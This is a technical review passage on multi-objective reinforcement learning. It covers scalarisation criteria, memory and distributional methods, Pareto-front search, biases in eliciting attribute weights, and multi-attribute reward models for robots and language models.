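The two loads for the exhibit may arrive at different hours or on different days. An agent that makes a sequence of decisions therefore needs both a combining rule and a point at which to apply it. It can apply the rule to each step, to each episode (one complete run of the task, such as a shift), or to the average over many episodes.

Let u be the combining rule, r₁, r₂ and so on the vectors of rewards the agent receives at each step, and E the average over episodes. The three criteria are:

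- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …]
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]
- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …])

If u is a weighted sum with weights w, all three equal w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], because weighting the attributes before adding and averaging gives the same result as weighting them after. An agent with successor features therefore never has to choose between the criteria.

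They come apart under the exhibit owner's rule, 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4xy. The table gives the scores without discounting.

| What happens | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loads go in one lift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One load goes in each lift | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The north load arrives in the morning and the south load in the afternoon | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Both lift plans deliver (0.5, 0.5) on average, so SER scores them equally. In the last row, the rewards are (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Each step scores 0.3 on its own because neither contains a pair, but the episode's total is (1, 1), which scores 1. ESR is the right criterion for this owner. It is ordinary expected utility, with the episode's total as the outcome.

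*It's a matter of timescale* gives an example that suits each criterion. SER suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day, because it cares about average power use and delay. ESR suits a patient who goes through a treatment once and cares about the outcome of that one course. RSR suits car collisions, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact, and the risks from many gentle bumps don't add up to the risk from one violent crash.

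### Three workers and three toxic tasks

The same paper argues that one problem can involve all three timescales, and tests this in a simulated workplace. Each day, three workers share out three toxic tasks, and the agent decides who does which. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) times 1 minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some random noise. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

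| Worker's skill | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

An episode lasts 30 days. The utility functions are S-shaped curves that score a worker's dose near 1 if it is well below a limit, 0.5 at the limit and near 0 well above it. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. The agent adds up the three workers' scores. For RSR, the researchers applied the daily curve to each day's doses. For ESR, they applied the monthly curve to each month's totals, and for SER, they applied it to the average monthly totals. A fourth agent maximised the product of all three scores.

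Each criterion needed its own algorithm:

| Criterion | Algorithm | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | A deep Q-network, which learns a value for each action | Keeps workers on the tasks that match their skill and rarely moves them |
| ESR | EUPG, which adjusts the policy by the utility of past and future rewards together | Rotates the workers so that each one's monthly total stays near 400 |
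| SER | NLPPO, which estimates the average totals and then applies the utility function | Rotates the two more skilled workers to keep them under the limit, and sacrifices the third |
| All three | MONES, which tries many variants of a policy and moves towards the ones that score best | Puts the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often than under SER |

Under the RSR schedule, daily doses stay within the limit, but one worker's total exposure becomes large. With the most skilled worker on the most toxic task each day, the daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8, all safely below the limit of 25. After 30 days, though, the most skilled worker has absorbed about 525. The ESR schedule has the opposite fault, since it sometimes exceeds the daily limit to even out the monthly totals.

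The researchers take the sacrifice of the third worker as a sign that the problem is too hard and the employer needs more staff or better protection. The arithmetic supports this interpretation. If each worker's daily dose is divided by 1 minus that worker's skill, the three results add up to 105, however the tasks are assigned. If all three workers received the same monthly dose, it would therefore be at least about 406, so no schedule can keep everyone under 400.

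The same arithmetic casts doubt on the comparison between ESR and SER. Three workers at 406 score about 0.47 each, or 1.4 together. A schedule that always gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task, and the most skilled worker the next most toxic, leads to monthly totals of about 188, 120 and 1,680, which together score 1.98. The noise mostly averages out over a month, so this schedule also scores better under ESR. The fair rotation that EUPG learned is therefore probably not the best policy under ESR, the criterion EUPG optimizes, and some of the difference between the schedules may come from the algorithms.

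The paper presents the experiment only as an illustration. The experiment used three random seeds and one invented workplace, and compared the schedules over 50 episodes. The combined score also doesn't protect individuals, because the agent adds up the workers' scores within each of the three factors before multiplying the factors together. Protecting the third worker would require a different rule, such as soft maximin, which gives most weight to whoever is doing worst.

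The point about timescales also applies outside the experiment. Doctors spread radiation therapy over many sessions because each session must spare the surrounding organs while the total dose must kill the tumour. Neither a sum of daily scores nor a score for the total dose can represent both the limit on each session and the requirement on the total.

### Remembering what has already happened

RSR is the easiest criterion to add to an agent with successor features. The designer computes u from the features at each step, appends the result as one more feature and gives it a weight of 1. This doesn't work for ESR, because once the agent has added up the features, it can only take weighted sums of the totals.

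An agent that maximises ESR also needs a memory. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows why with a two-step task. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and always reaches the same state. In the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the smaller of its two reward totals. If the agent remembers the first reward, it can pick the other one and always end with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it sees only its current state, it picks the wrong reward half the time, and its utility averages 2.

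The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the rewards so far. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use it to turn ESR into a standard problem with a single reward. At each step, their agent receives the amount by which that step raises the utility of the running total:

u(total so far + new reward) − u(total so far)

For the exhibit, the first load to arrive earns 0.3 and the second earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These amounts always add up to the utility of the whole episode, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise them. If u is a weighted sum, the amount a load earns doesn't depend on what arrived before it, so the agent needs no memory of earlier loads.

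Memory makes learning harder because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of state and running total. If it learns from recordings, the recordings have to cover the running totals as well as the states. For example, a robot whose owner forgives one breakage per shift needs examples of what to do in the lobby both before and after its first breakage.

With discounting, a reward that arrives later counts for less, so the running total has to be in the right units. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, do this with a quantity they call stock. After each step the agent adds the new reward to its stock and divides by γ:

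new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 becomes a stock of 1 at the next step, where it counts as much as a reward of 1 received then. The designer can also choose the stock an agent starts with. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this to set the target score for a single trained agent in the video game Pong, and the agent achieved a range of scores without retraining.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it operates, since without them it can't update its running total, a practical consequence that earlier work had missed. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy needs rewards only while it is learning. Continuing to supply them takes no extra effort in a video game, but researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids often measure the rewards with thermal cameras, motion capture or accelerometers,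 which the finished robot wouldn't otherwise need. If a person inspects the delivery robot's parcels for damage during training, someone has to keep inspecting them afterwards, and quickly enough for the robot to use the result in the same shift.

A learned model of the rewards can replace the real ones, but this changes which policy is best. In the two-step task, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever reward actually came. The agent would again have to guess, and its average utility would be 2. Suppose another first action always led to a total of (3, 3), for a utility of 3. That is worse than the remembering policy achieves with real rewards, which is 4, but better than guessing with modelled rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the modelled rewards from the start if the real rewards won't be available after deployment.

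The agent doesn't need the extra memory in tasks where the running total is the same every time it reaches a given state. This may be the case if nothing in the environment is random, or if all the rewards come at the end of an episode.

### Mixing policies to improve an average

SER poses a different problem, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does in its other episodes. Suppose that one action leads to totals of (9, 1), another to (4, 4) and a third to (1, 9), and that u is log x + log y, which favours balance. Under ESR, the best action gives (4, 4), which scores log 16, while the others each score log 9. Under SER, the agent does better than any single action by choosing between (9, 1) and (1, 9) with equal probability, because the average is (5, 5), which scores log 25. Kim and colleagues work through an example with the same scores.

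An agent usually improves its policy one state at a time, but here whether it should choose (9, 1) more often depends on how often it already chooses (1, 9). Kim and colleagues' method instead jointly adjusts how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

The test used a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in each of 100 episodes. The SER policy served only one group in some episodes and only the other group in the rest. In one situation, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first. A company that reports annual averages might consider the SER policy fair, but a passenger who rides once would be unlikely to.

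The method can also apply one rule to each episode and another to the averages of the results:

G(E[F(total)])

Here F turns an episode's total into one or more utilities, and G combines their averages. The formula reduces to SER when F is simple and to ESR when G is simple. *It's a matter of timescale* describes combining timescales as a gap in the literature, and this formula partly fills it. A designer could also include the daily scale by adding each day's harm as an extra reward. But the method needs G to be concave, meaning that each further gain counts for less, and the S-shaped toxicity curves are not concave.

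In another test, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to cover the most ground for its effort. When they put heavy emphasis on saving effort, it walked in a crouch and fell in 21.3% of episodes. They then added a third attribute, how far the torso was above the height at which the simulator counts a fall, and made the penalty grow steeply as an episode's total fell short. With these changes, the walker fell in 1.7% of episodes.

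*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* aims to handle rules on averages without retraining for each one. When the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of visits to states, some deterministic policy is always best, so an agent with ordinary forward-backward representations may never learn to act at random. It then has no good policy for a goal such as "try everything equally often".

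The soft version adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of the vector z controls how much the bonus matters. At length 0 the policy acts completely at random, and as the length approaches 1 it becomes deterministic. Given a new utility function, the agent samples 1,024 values of z and predicts how often each policy would visit each state. It then applies the utility function to these predictions and follows the best policy.

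In a simple test environment, the researchers compared both versions on seven kinds of objective. Each version used an additional model to predict its visits. The scores for some of the objectives were:

| Objective | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of visits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Explore as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Imitate an agent that acts partly at random | 0.77 | 0.83 |
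| Satisfy a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average of all seven | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The score for constraints varied greatly between the three runs. Without the additional model, the soft version averaged only 0.63, so much of its advantage depends on accurate predictions of where each policy will lead.

The researchers also tested both versions in four harder simulations, including a walker and a four-legged robot. The soft version was far better at matching another agent's states and actions together. On the walker, its mismatch with a partly random agent was 1.48, compared with 9.40 for the ordinary version. When they compared only the states, the two versions were nearly equal, at 5.25 and 5.35.

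This method applies the utility function to average visits, so it is closer to SER than to ESR. If the robot's states record only the load that has just arrived, the average visits can't show whether two loads tend to arrive in the same episode. A state that means "both loads have arrived" would solve this, but the robot would again have to remember its deliveries.

### Predicting the whole distribution

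The memory-based method for ESR builds the combining rule into the reward. If the exhibit's owner decides that the loads are duplicates after all, the running totals are still correct, but the agent has learned its values and policy for the old rule. An agent that predicts the full distribution of its totals can apply the new rule to its existing predictions.

The distributional successor measure does this for a given policy. Dayan's successor representation averages over possible futures, whereas the distributional measure represents them separately. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a T-shaped maze, where a policy turns right half the time, turns left a third of the time and otherwise goes back. If the right arm is worth 6 and everything else nothing, the successor representation gives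 an average of 3, while the distributional measure gives an even chance of 6 or 0. Training the distributional measure requires no rewards, so the agent can use it to calculate the distribution of returns for any reward that depends only on the state. Each possible future also includes all the deliveries and damage from the same run, which is the joint information that a multiplicative rule requires.

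Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with a set of generative models, each of which learns to produce the states of one possible future. They tested the models on a swinging pendulum and on a point blown around a square by random winds. In the pendulum test, their forecasts for new rewards were much closer to the true distributions than those of a world model that simulated one step at a time and accumulated errors as it went.

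In the windy square, they compared two policies under rewards that the models had not been trained on. For one of these rewards, one policy had the higher average, while the other did better in its worst 40% of outcomes. The models ranked the policies correctly on both measures.

Predicting several totals jointly is harder than predicting one. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) notes that some earlier methods learned a separate distribution for each total, and others had no guarantee of settling on the right answer. A standard approach stores the probability of each point on a fixed grid, but the usual proof that it works fails with more than one reward. The researchers repaired the proof by letting some of the stored "probabilities" be negative, as long as they all still add up to 1. They also analysed a method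 that stores a sample of possible totals. Its error bound grows only moderately with the number of rewards, and halves when the sample is four times as large.

Like ordinary successor features, these distributions describe a policy the agent already has, so the owner still needs a way to find a better one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a method in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*. Their agent learns from a set of recordings which long-run totals are possible from each state. It also learns a second model that gives the action leading to any chosen total. When it receives a new reward, it estimates the weights, picks the highest-scoring total that is reasonably likely given the recordings, and takes the corresponding action.

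This agent scored highest on five of six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. On one medium-sized maze it scored 631, and the best alternative scored 418. On two kitchen tasks it scored 43 and 46, while no alternative exceeded 11. It did less well with a one-legged hopping robot, scoring 566 at hopping forward, while a planner-style method that trained on each task scored 982. The agent could also join parts of different recordings. When the recordings showed a robot arm completing each half of a task but never the whole, it succeeded in 40% to 66% of trials, and two methods that can't combine recordings never succeeded.

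Zhu and colleagues use "distribution" for the range of outcomes an agent could reach by choosing different actions, whereas Wiltzer and colleagues use it for the spread that chance produces under one policy. The theory from Zhu and colleagues assumes that the environment is not random. If it is, the agent may treat a lucky outcome as one it can choose. For example, recordings of the one-lift plan would show both loads arriving on half the days, and the agent might "choose" that outcome although no action can guarantee it. Some of the maze data did include random disturbances, so the method tolerates some randomness.

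Zhu and colleagues still score the totals with a weighted sum. In a predictable environment, the agent could in principle sample possible totals and score them with any rule, as long as it first added what it had already earned to each total.

Some goals require an agent to learn distributions and also keep a memory, the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that learning distributions without stock lets an agent optimise only the goals that ordinary methods can already handle. Stock with ordinary values is enough to optimise expected utilities, including ESR. With both distributions and stock, an agent can optimise some further goals that depend on the shape of the whole distribution.

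### Trade-offs that linear weights miss

A designer who doesn't yet know the owner's combining rule might want to offer the owner the Pareto front, which is the set of policies that can't be improved on one attribute without doing worse on another. Searching for these policies by trying many sets of linear weights can miss much of the front.

The totals (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) are all on the front if the agent has to pick one action. With equal weights they score 5, 4 and 5. Any other weights raise one extreme's score above 5 and leave (4, 4) at 4, so the agent never picks (4, 4). The same is true wherever the front is concave, meaning it curves inwards between its ends.

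Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The Pareto front is concave and has ten solutions. They trained agents with 11 sets of linear weights and repeated the experiment ten times. The agents settled on only two solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one.

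They also tried the Chebyshev rule, which multiplies each attribute's shortfall from an ideal value by a weight and scores an option by the largest result. With an ideal of (9, 9) and equal weights, it does choose (4, 4), whose largest shortfall is 5, compared with 8 for the alternatives. In the submarine game, however, it found only three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options for each action instead of reducing them to one number, found nine.

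Hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the space of possible results a set of solutions dominates, barely reflects this difference. The linear weights found only the two extremes and scored 778, about 3% below the 802 for Pareto Q-learning, which offers the owner nine choices.

Whether the missing solutions matter depends on whether the criterion is SER or ESR. After discounting, the nearest treasure gives (1, −1) and the most valuable gives (18.61, −8.64). An agent that alternates between them averages about (9.8, −4.8), which beats one of the solutions in between, (6.78, −7.46), on both objectives. Under SER, the owner loses nothing by missing that solution if the agent can mix policies and the designer works out the right mixture. Under ESR, an owner who wants a moderate treasure from every voyage can't get one by alternating between a small one and a large one.

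Linear weights don't always do worse than the alternatives. In a version of the four-room task that Barreto and colleagues used for successor features, Shah and Jeewa tried 64 sets of weights for three kinds of object. The linear rule found 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71, and the Chebyshev rule found nine with a hypervolume of 49. The shape of the Pareto front is unknown for this task, so they couldn't say how many solutions both rules had missed. Pareto Q-learning might have shown this, but it stores values in tables, and the task had too many states for that.

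## Choosing the attributes and finding the weights

An owner can use Shah and Jeewa's 64 sets of weights to see which trade-offs an agent can make, but still has to choose among them. Someone also has to decide which attributes to measure. Decision analysts do both by interviewing people, and have studied the errors in their answers for decades. Machine-learning researchers try to learn the attributes and weights from rewards and comparisons, and run into several of the same errors.

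### From objectives to attributes

An analyst starts by asking what the person wants to achieve or avoid. The delivery robot's owner might list more deliveries, less damage, a faster robot and fewer complaints. The analyst then asks why each one matters. If speed matters only as a means to more deliveries, the analyst takes it off the list.

It is harder to decide whether complaints should have their own weight. Suppose half of all broken items lead to a complaint, and the owner gives a broken item a weight of −2 and a complaint −1. Each breakage then lowers the score by 2.5 on average. This is correct if the −2 covers only the broken item, but if the owner already had the angry customer in mind when choosing it, the extra 0.5 counts the complaint twice.

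Analysts arrange the remaining objectives in a value tree, where a broad objective such as "little damage" branches into broken parcels and scratched doors. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) advises including everything relevant while keeping the tree as small as possible, and reports that building the tree takes most of the time in real applications. The 61 environmental and energy decisions collected in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) had trees with between 3 and 51 lowest-level objectives.

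Each of these objectives needs an attribute to measure it. Some have a natural one, such as the number of broken items, and others need a constructed scale. Analysts may also settle for a proxy, such as emissions in place of the illness they cause. In a pollution experiment that Marttunen and colleagues cite, people gave emissions too much weight compared with illness. When people weigh a proxy like this, they have to judge both how much illness the emissions cause and how bad illness is, which mixes prediction with valuation again. One remedy is to have experts estimate how emissions affect illness and ask the public only about the final outcomes, although lay people may find broad objectives harder to understand.

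### A weight needs a range

With an additive evaluator, analysts often score each attribute from 0, for the worst level among the options, to 1, for the best. An attribute's weight is then the value of moving it from worst to best while the other attributes stay fixed. Analysts call this change a swing.

The robot's three policies were P, with 9 deliveries and 5 damaged items; Q, with 3 deliveries and no damaged items; and R, with 8 deliveries and 1 damaged item. For swing weighting, the analyst asks the owner to imagine a shift with the worst level of each attribute, 3 deliveries and 5 damaged items, and to pick the attribute they would most like to move to its best level. The owner picks damage, which gets 100 points. The owner then judges that going from 3 deliveries to 9 would be worth 60% as much as going from 5 damaged items to none, so deliveries get 60 points. Dividing each score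 by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for damage and 0.375 for deliveries.

The analyst can check this with a trade-off question, asking how many damaged items would make a shift with 3 deliveries exactly as good as one with 9 deliveries and 5 damaged items. The owner says two. The whole swing in deliveries, from 3 to 9, is therefore worth as much as avoiding three of the five damaged items, which is again 60% of the swing in damage.

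| Policy | Delivery score | Damage score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| R | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

These weights represent the same preferences as (1, −2). Each delivery adds 0.375 / 6 = 0.0625 to the value, and each damaged item subtracts 0.625 / 5 = 0.125, which is twice as much.

Suppose the building's managers ban P. Deliveries now range only from 3 to 8, and damage from 0 to 1. The owner's preferences are the same, but the swing in deliveries is worth 5 and the swing in damage 2, so the weights should become 0.71 for deliveries and 0.29 for damage. With these weights, the owner correctly chooses R. An owner who kept the old weights would score Q at 0.625 and R at 0.375 and wrongly choose Q. So "damage matters more than deliveries" has no definite meaning without specific amounts of each.

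*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the same point about weighted averages in general: if the weights stay constant, the final ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales. Weights per unit, such as (1, −2), avoid this problem because one damaged item counts the same whatever the options are. The problem returns if a designer rescales an agent's features to run from 0 to 1 without adjusting the weights.

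### How much people adjust

People change their weights when attribute ranges change, but not by enough. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured the change with an index that is 1 if the weights change as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't change at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their index values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

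How the analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the range sensitivity index as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Trade-off questions also put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

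Perhaps people who rate importance already have a familiar range in mind and see no reason to change it for one decision. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, and in five of them participants didn't respond to ranges. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for the ranges they had specified.

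Monat shows how much the error can matter with the example of a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, and the most expensive is the best in every other respect. If the price scale runs from the most expensive car to the cheapest, the $200 difference between them gets the full weight of 0.7. The cheapest car then scores 7 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 3 (the paper prints 0.3).

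If the buyer regards $12,000 as an excellent price and $20,000 as a terrible one, $200 is only a fortieth of that range. Adjusting every weight for its attribute's range cuts the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. With an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's swing weighting, the weight on price is 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat proposes keeping the wide scale, from a terrible price to an excellent one, and asking for ordinary importance weights. This method was tested with 42 students and staff, using similar cars. Everyone ranked the middle car above the cheapest with this method, but six people reversed the two with swing weights. Monat treats the reversal as an error, but the cheapest car cost $100 less and was worse only by one mile per gallon and one point for style, so some people might really prefer it. Monat also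 deliberately chose cases where swing weighting was likely to perform badly.

Ranges still matter with the wide scale. The participants' "terrible" prices ran from $22,000 to $60,000. If a buyer names a higher "terrible" price, each dollar counts for less unless the weight on price rises to match.

### Splitting an objective

People also tend to give an objective more weight when it is divided into more attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives presented in more detail received significantly more weight under several weighting techniques.

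In one experiment reported by Pöyhönen, participants gave an objective an average weight of 0.47 when they saw it as a whole. When they saw it as four attributes and the competing objective as two, the weights of the four added up to 0.64, close to the 0.67 they would have had if all six attributes had been weighted equally.

Individual results vary widely around the average. One participant was almost perfectly consistent, giving an objective a weight of 0.77 as a whole and a total of 0.79 when it was split into four parts. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) therefore warns against using group averages to draw conclusions about individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen) found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight.

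One explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea to estimate and correct the bias. For example, suppose the robot's owner would ideally give damage a weight of 0.4, but moves only halfway there from equal weights. With deliveries and damage as the only attributes, damage starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.45. If the analyst divides damage into three kinds, their combined weight starts at 0.75 and ends at 0.575. An analyst who knew that the owner moved only halfway could recover the 0.4.

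Pöyhönen suggests that the numbers people give to attributes mostly reflect how they rank them. A person who starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points might rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, starting with 100 for the most important, might rate them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

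In the real decisions that Marttunen and colleagues collected, people nearly always weighted the main objectives first and then divided each weight among the objectives below it. This can create an error in the other direction. If two branches each get a weight of 0.5, the objectives average 0.25 in a branch of two and 0.1 in a branch of five. The collected weights showed signs of this pattern, but no general tendency to give the main objectives equal weight. Nobody knows the correct weights in these cases, though, and the objectives in a small branch may simply be more important.

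Warning people about the splitting bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training with students and local residents in a real decision about regulating a lake and river. Marttunen and colleagues report that the bias appeared even among people who had been told to avoid it, and that some students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise. Some analysts therefore ask for the weights of the main objectives before showing how those objectives are divided. Pöyhönen recommends asking about an attribute both as a whole and in parts, and discussing any inconsistency with the person.

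### Learning weights from overall judgments

An analyst can also ask people to judge whole options and infer the weights by regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights inferred by regression responded better to changes in an attribute's range than weights people stated as ratios. Weber and colleagues found that methods based on whole options also reduced the splitting bias somewhat. An agent with successor features can similarly infer its weights by regressing observed rewards on features.

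Regression can't separate attributes that always change together. Suppose every broken item in the robot's data led to one complaint, and each such event had a reward of −3. Weights on breakages and complaints of −3 and 0, 0 and −3, or −2 and −1 would all fit perfectly. But if the robot breaks something and nobody complains, these weights predict rewards of −3, 0 and −2 respectively. To find the right weights, the robot needs examples of breakages without complaints, or complaints without breakages, rather than more data of the same kind.

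If nobody supplies numerical rewards, an agent can learn a reward model from comparisons. A person looks at two outcomes, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

probability of picking A = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where R is the score from the reward model. If A scores 2 points more than B, the person should pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people actually made. Developers of language models often use this method, with a single score for each answer.

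A multi-attribute reward model gives several scores instead. Like the customer's and manager's ratings of the delivery robot, these scores are judgments rather than forecasts. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the first answer has the higher total, 0.69 to 0.66. With equal weights, the second does, 0.70 to 0.55. The developer can change the weights without retraining the reward model, but a chatbot already trained on the old total still follows a policy suited to the old weights.

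Developers can divide the reward in several ways. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, describe one method that rewards separate passages and categories within an answer, and others that train a network on each objective separately and then blend the networks' parameters. They blended two policies for a simulated running robot, each trained on a different teacher's preferences. An 80–20 blend scored 2,332 by the first teacher's standards and 1,485 by the second's, but an even blend scored only 820 and 498. Blending seems to require networks that have stayed similar during training, as language models may do when they start from the same base model. They also describe Vector Policy Optimization, a 2026 method that trains a language model to produce a set of answers suited to different weights, which improves later searches for the best answer.

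Rubric rewards replace general attributes with a checklist for the task. A grader, usually another language model, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward combines the results. Adikari and colleagues note that rubrics become less reliable if they cover the task poorly or their criteria are correlated. These problems resemble the missing objectives and double counting that analysts worry about. Splitting an attribute into more criteria can also increase its weight. If a rubric has eight one-point criteria for accuracy and two for tone, accuracy makes up 80% of the reward, whether or not the rubric's writer intended that.

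### One reward model for each teacher

LEMUR learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers, who may want different things. The agent first explores without rewards to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of 50-step clips, and a reward model learns from that teacher's choices alone. The agent trains six policies that weight the teachers differently and share their experience. Whenever the reward models change, the agent recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience. At the end, each user can pick the policy that suits them best.

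Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on landing a spacecraft, hopping, running and closing a drawer with a robot arm. The main experiments used two computer programs as teachers, each judging the clips by its own weighted sum of rewards hidden from the agent. The researchers compared LEMUR with five other methods. One pooled all the comparisons into a single reward model, and another learned separate reward models but trained one policy on their average. Both made little progress on any task. The other three did better on some tasks, but LEMUR came closest overall to the performance of an agent trained on the true rewards.

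The closest competitor was PbMORL, which also trains six policies but learns from pooled comparisons. On hopping, LEMUR's policies had a hypervolume of 3.67 million and PbMORL's had 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the two were within one standard deviation of each other, and PbMORL had the higher average on two of them. On another measure, which gives most weight to the less satisfied teacher, LEMUR scored higher on running, by 4,886 to 3,313.

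The comparison with the single-policy methods is less convincing. For each teacher, the researchers recorded the best recent result from any of LEMUR's six policies, so the two teachers' scores could come from different policies, while the averaging method's scores both came from its single policy.

The teachers on the running task also agreed more than their description as "conflicting" suggests. One gave weights of 0.6 to speed and 0.4 to saving energy, and the other reversed them. Across the five blended policies tested, the second teacher's score was always between 61% and 64% of the first's. Averaging these teachers gives equal weights, which is a sensible goal, so averaging alone can't explain why the single policy learned so little. Part of the reason may be that it had no other policies to share experience with. Removing this sharing harmed LEMUR more than any other change in the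 same experiment.

When the teachers disagreed more strongly, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for one and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, LEMUR kept more than 90% of the performance of the agent with true rewards. It also learned adequate running policies from 260 comparisons per teacher, instead of the usual 3,900.

Members of the research team then acted as two human teachers, one favouring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under half an hour. Training on one teacher alone produced long bounds for the first and a low crouch for the second, while LEMUR learned a compromise. This shows that people can provide the comparisons, but not how well the method would work with teachers who know nothing about it.

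### Asking a language model for each attribute

A person can also state the rule for combining the attributes and ask a language model only for the predictions. In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) does this with a prompt that defines each attribute and gives a formula for the utility. Marom asks the model to list possible answers, estimate each attribute for every answer, calculate the utilities and return the answer with the highest one. A user whose values change can edit the formula without changing the definitions.

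Marom recommends multiplying the scores for conditions that an answer must meet and adding the scores for qualities that can make up for one another. To tell the two apart, the user asks whether an answer that failed completely on one attribute but did well on all the others would still be worth considering.

The test used film ratings from 20 people. Given the first 100 films a person had rated, a language model had to recommend ten of the next 50. A recommendation counted as correct only if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the person had rated it at least 4 out of 5. UtilityMax told the model to maximise

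expected rating × probability of comedy × probability of romance

A basic prompt instead told the model that the person was in the mood for comedy and romance films, and a stricter one also told it to suggest only films in these genres. The table gives two scores for each prompt, averaged over 20 runs per person. The first is the share of the ten recommendations that were correct, and the second gives extra credit for putting correct films near the top.

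| Language model | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt | UtilityMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.418, 0.570 | 0.421, 0.559 | 0.471, 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.532, 0.739 | 0.518, 0.712 | 0.578, 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.417, 0.575 | 0.449, 0.601 | 0.496, 0.667 |

UtilityMax was better in every case, by about half a correct film out of ten. However, only its formula clearly required each film to belong to both genres, by giving a score of zero to any film with no romance. A plain request for "films that are both comedies and romances" might have produced much of the same improvement, but Marom didn't test one.

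Multiplying separate estimates is correct only if the attributes are independent once the answer is fixed, which the two loads in the robot's one-lift plan are not. Marom allows one kind of dependence, where one event is a precondition for another. For example, the model can estimate the chance that a parcel arrives and the chance that it is undamaged if it arrives, then multiply the two.

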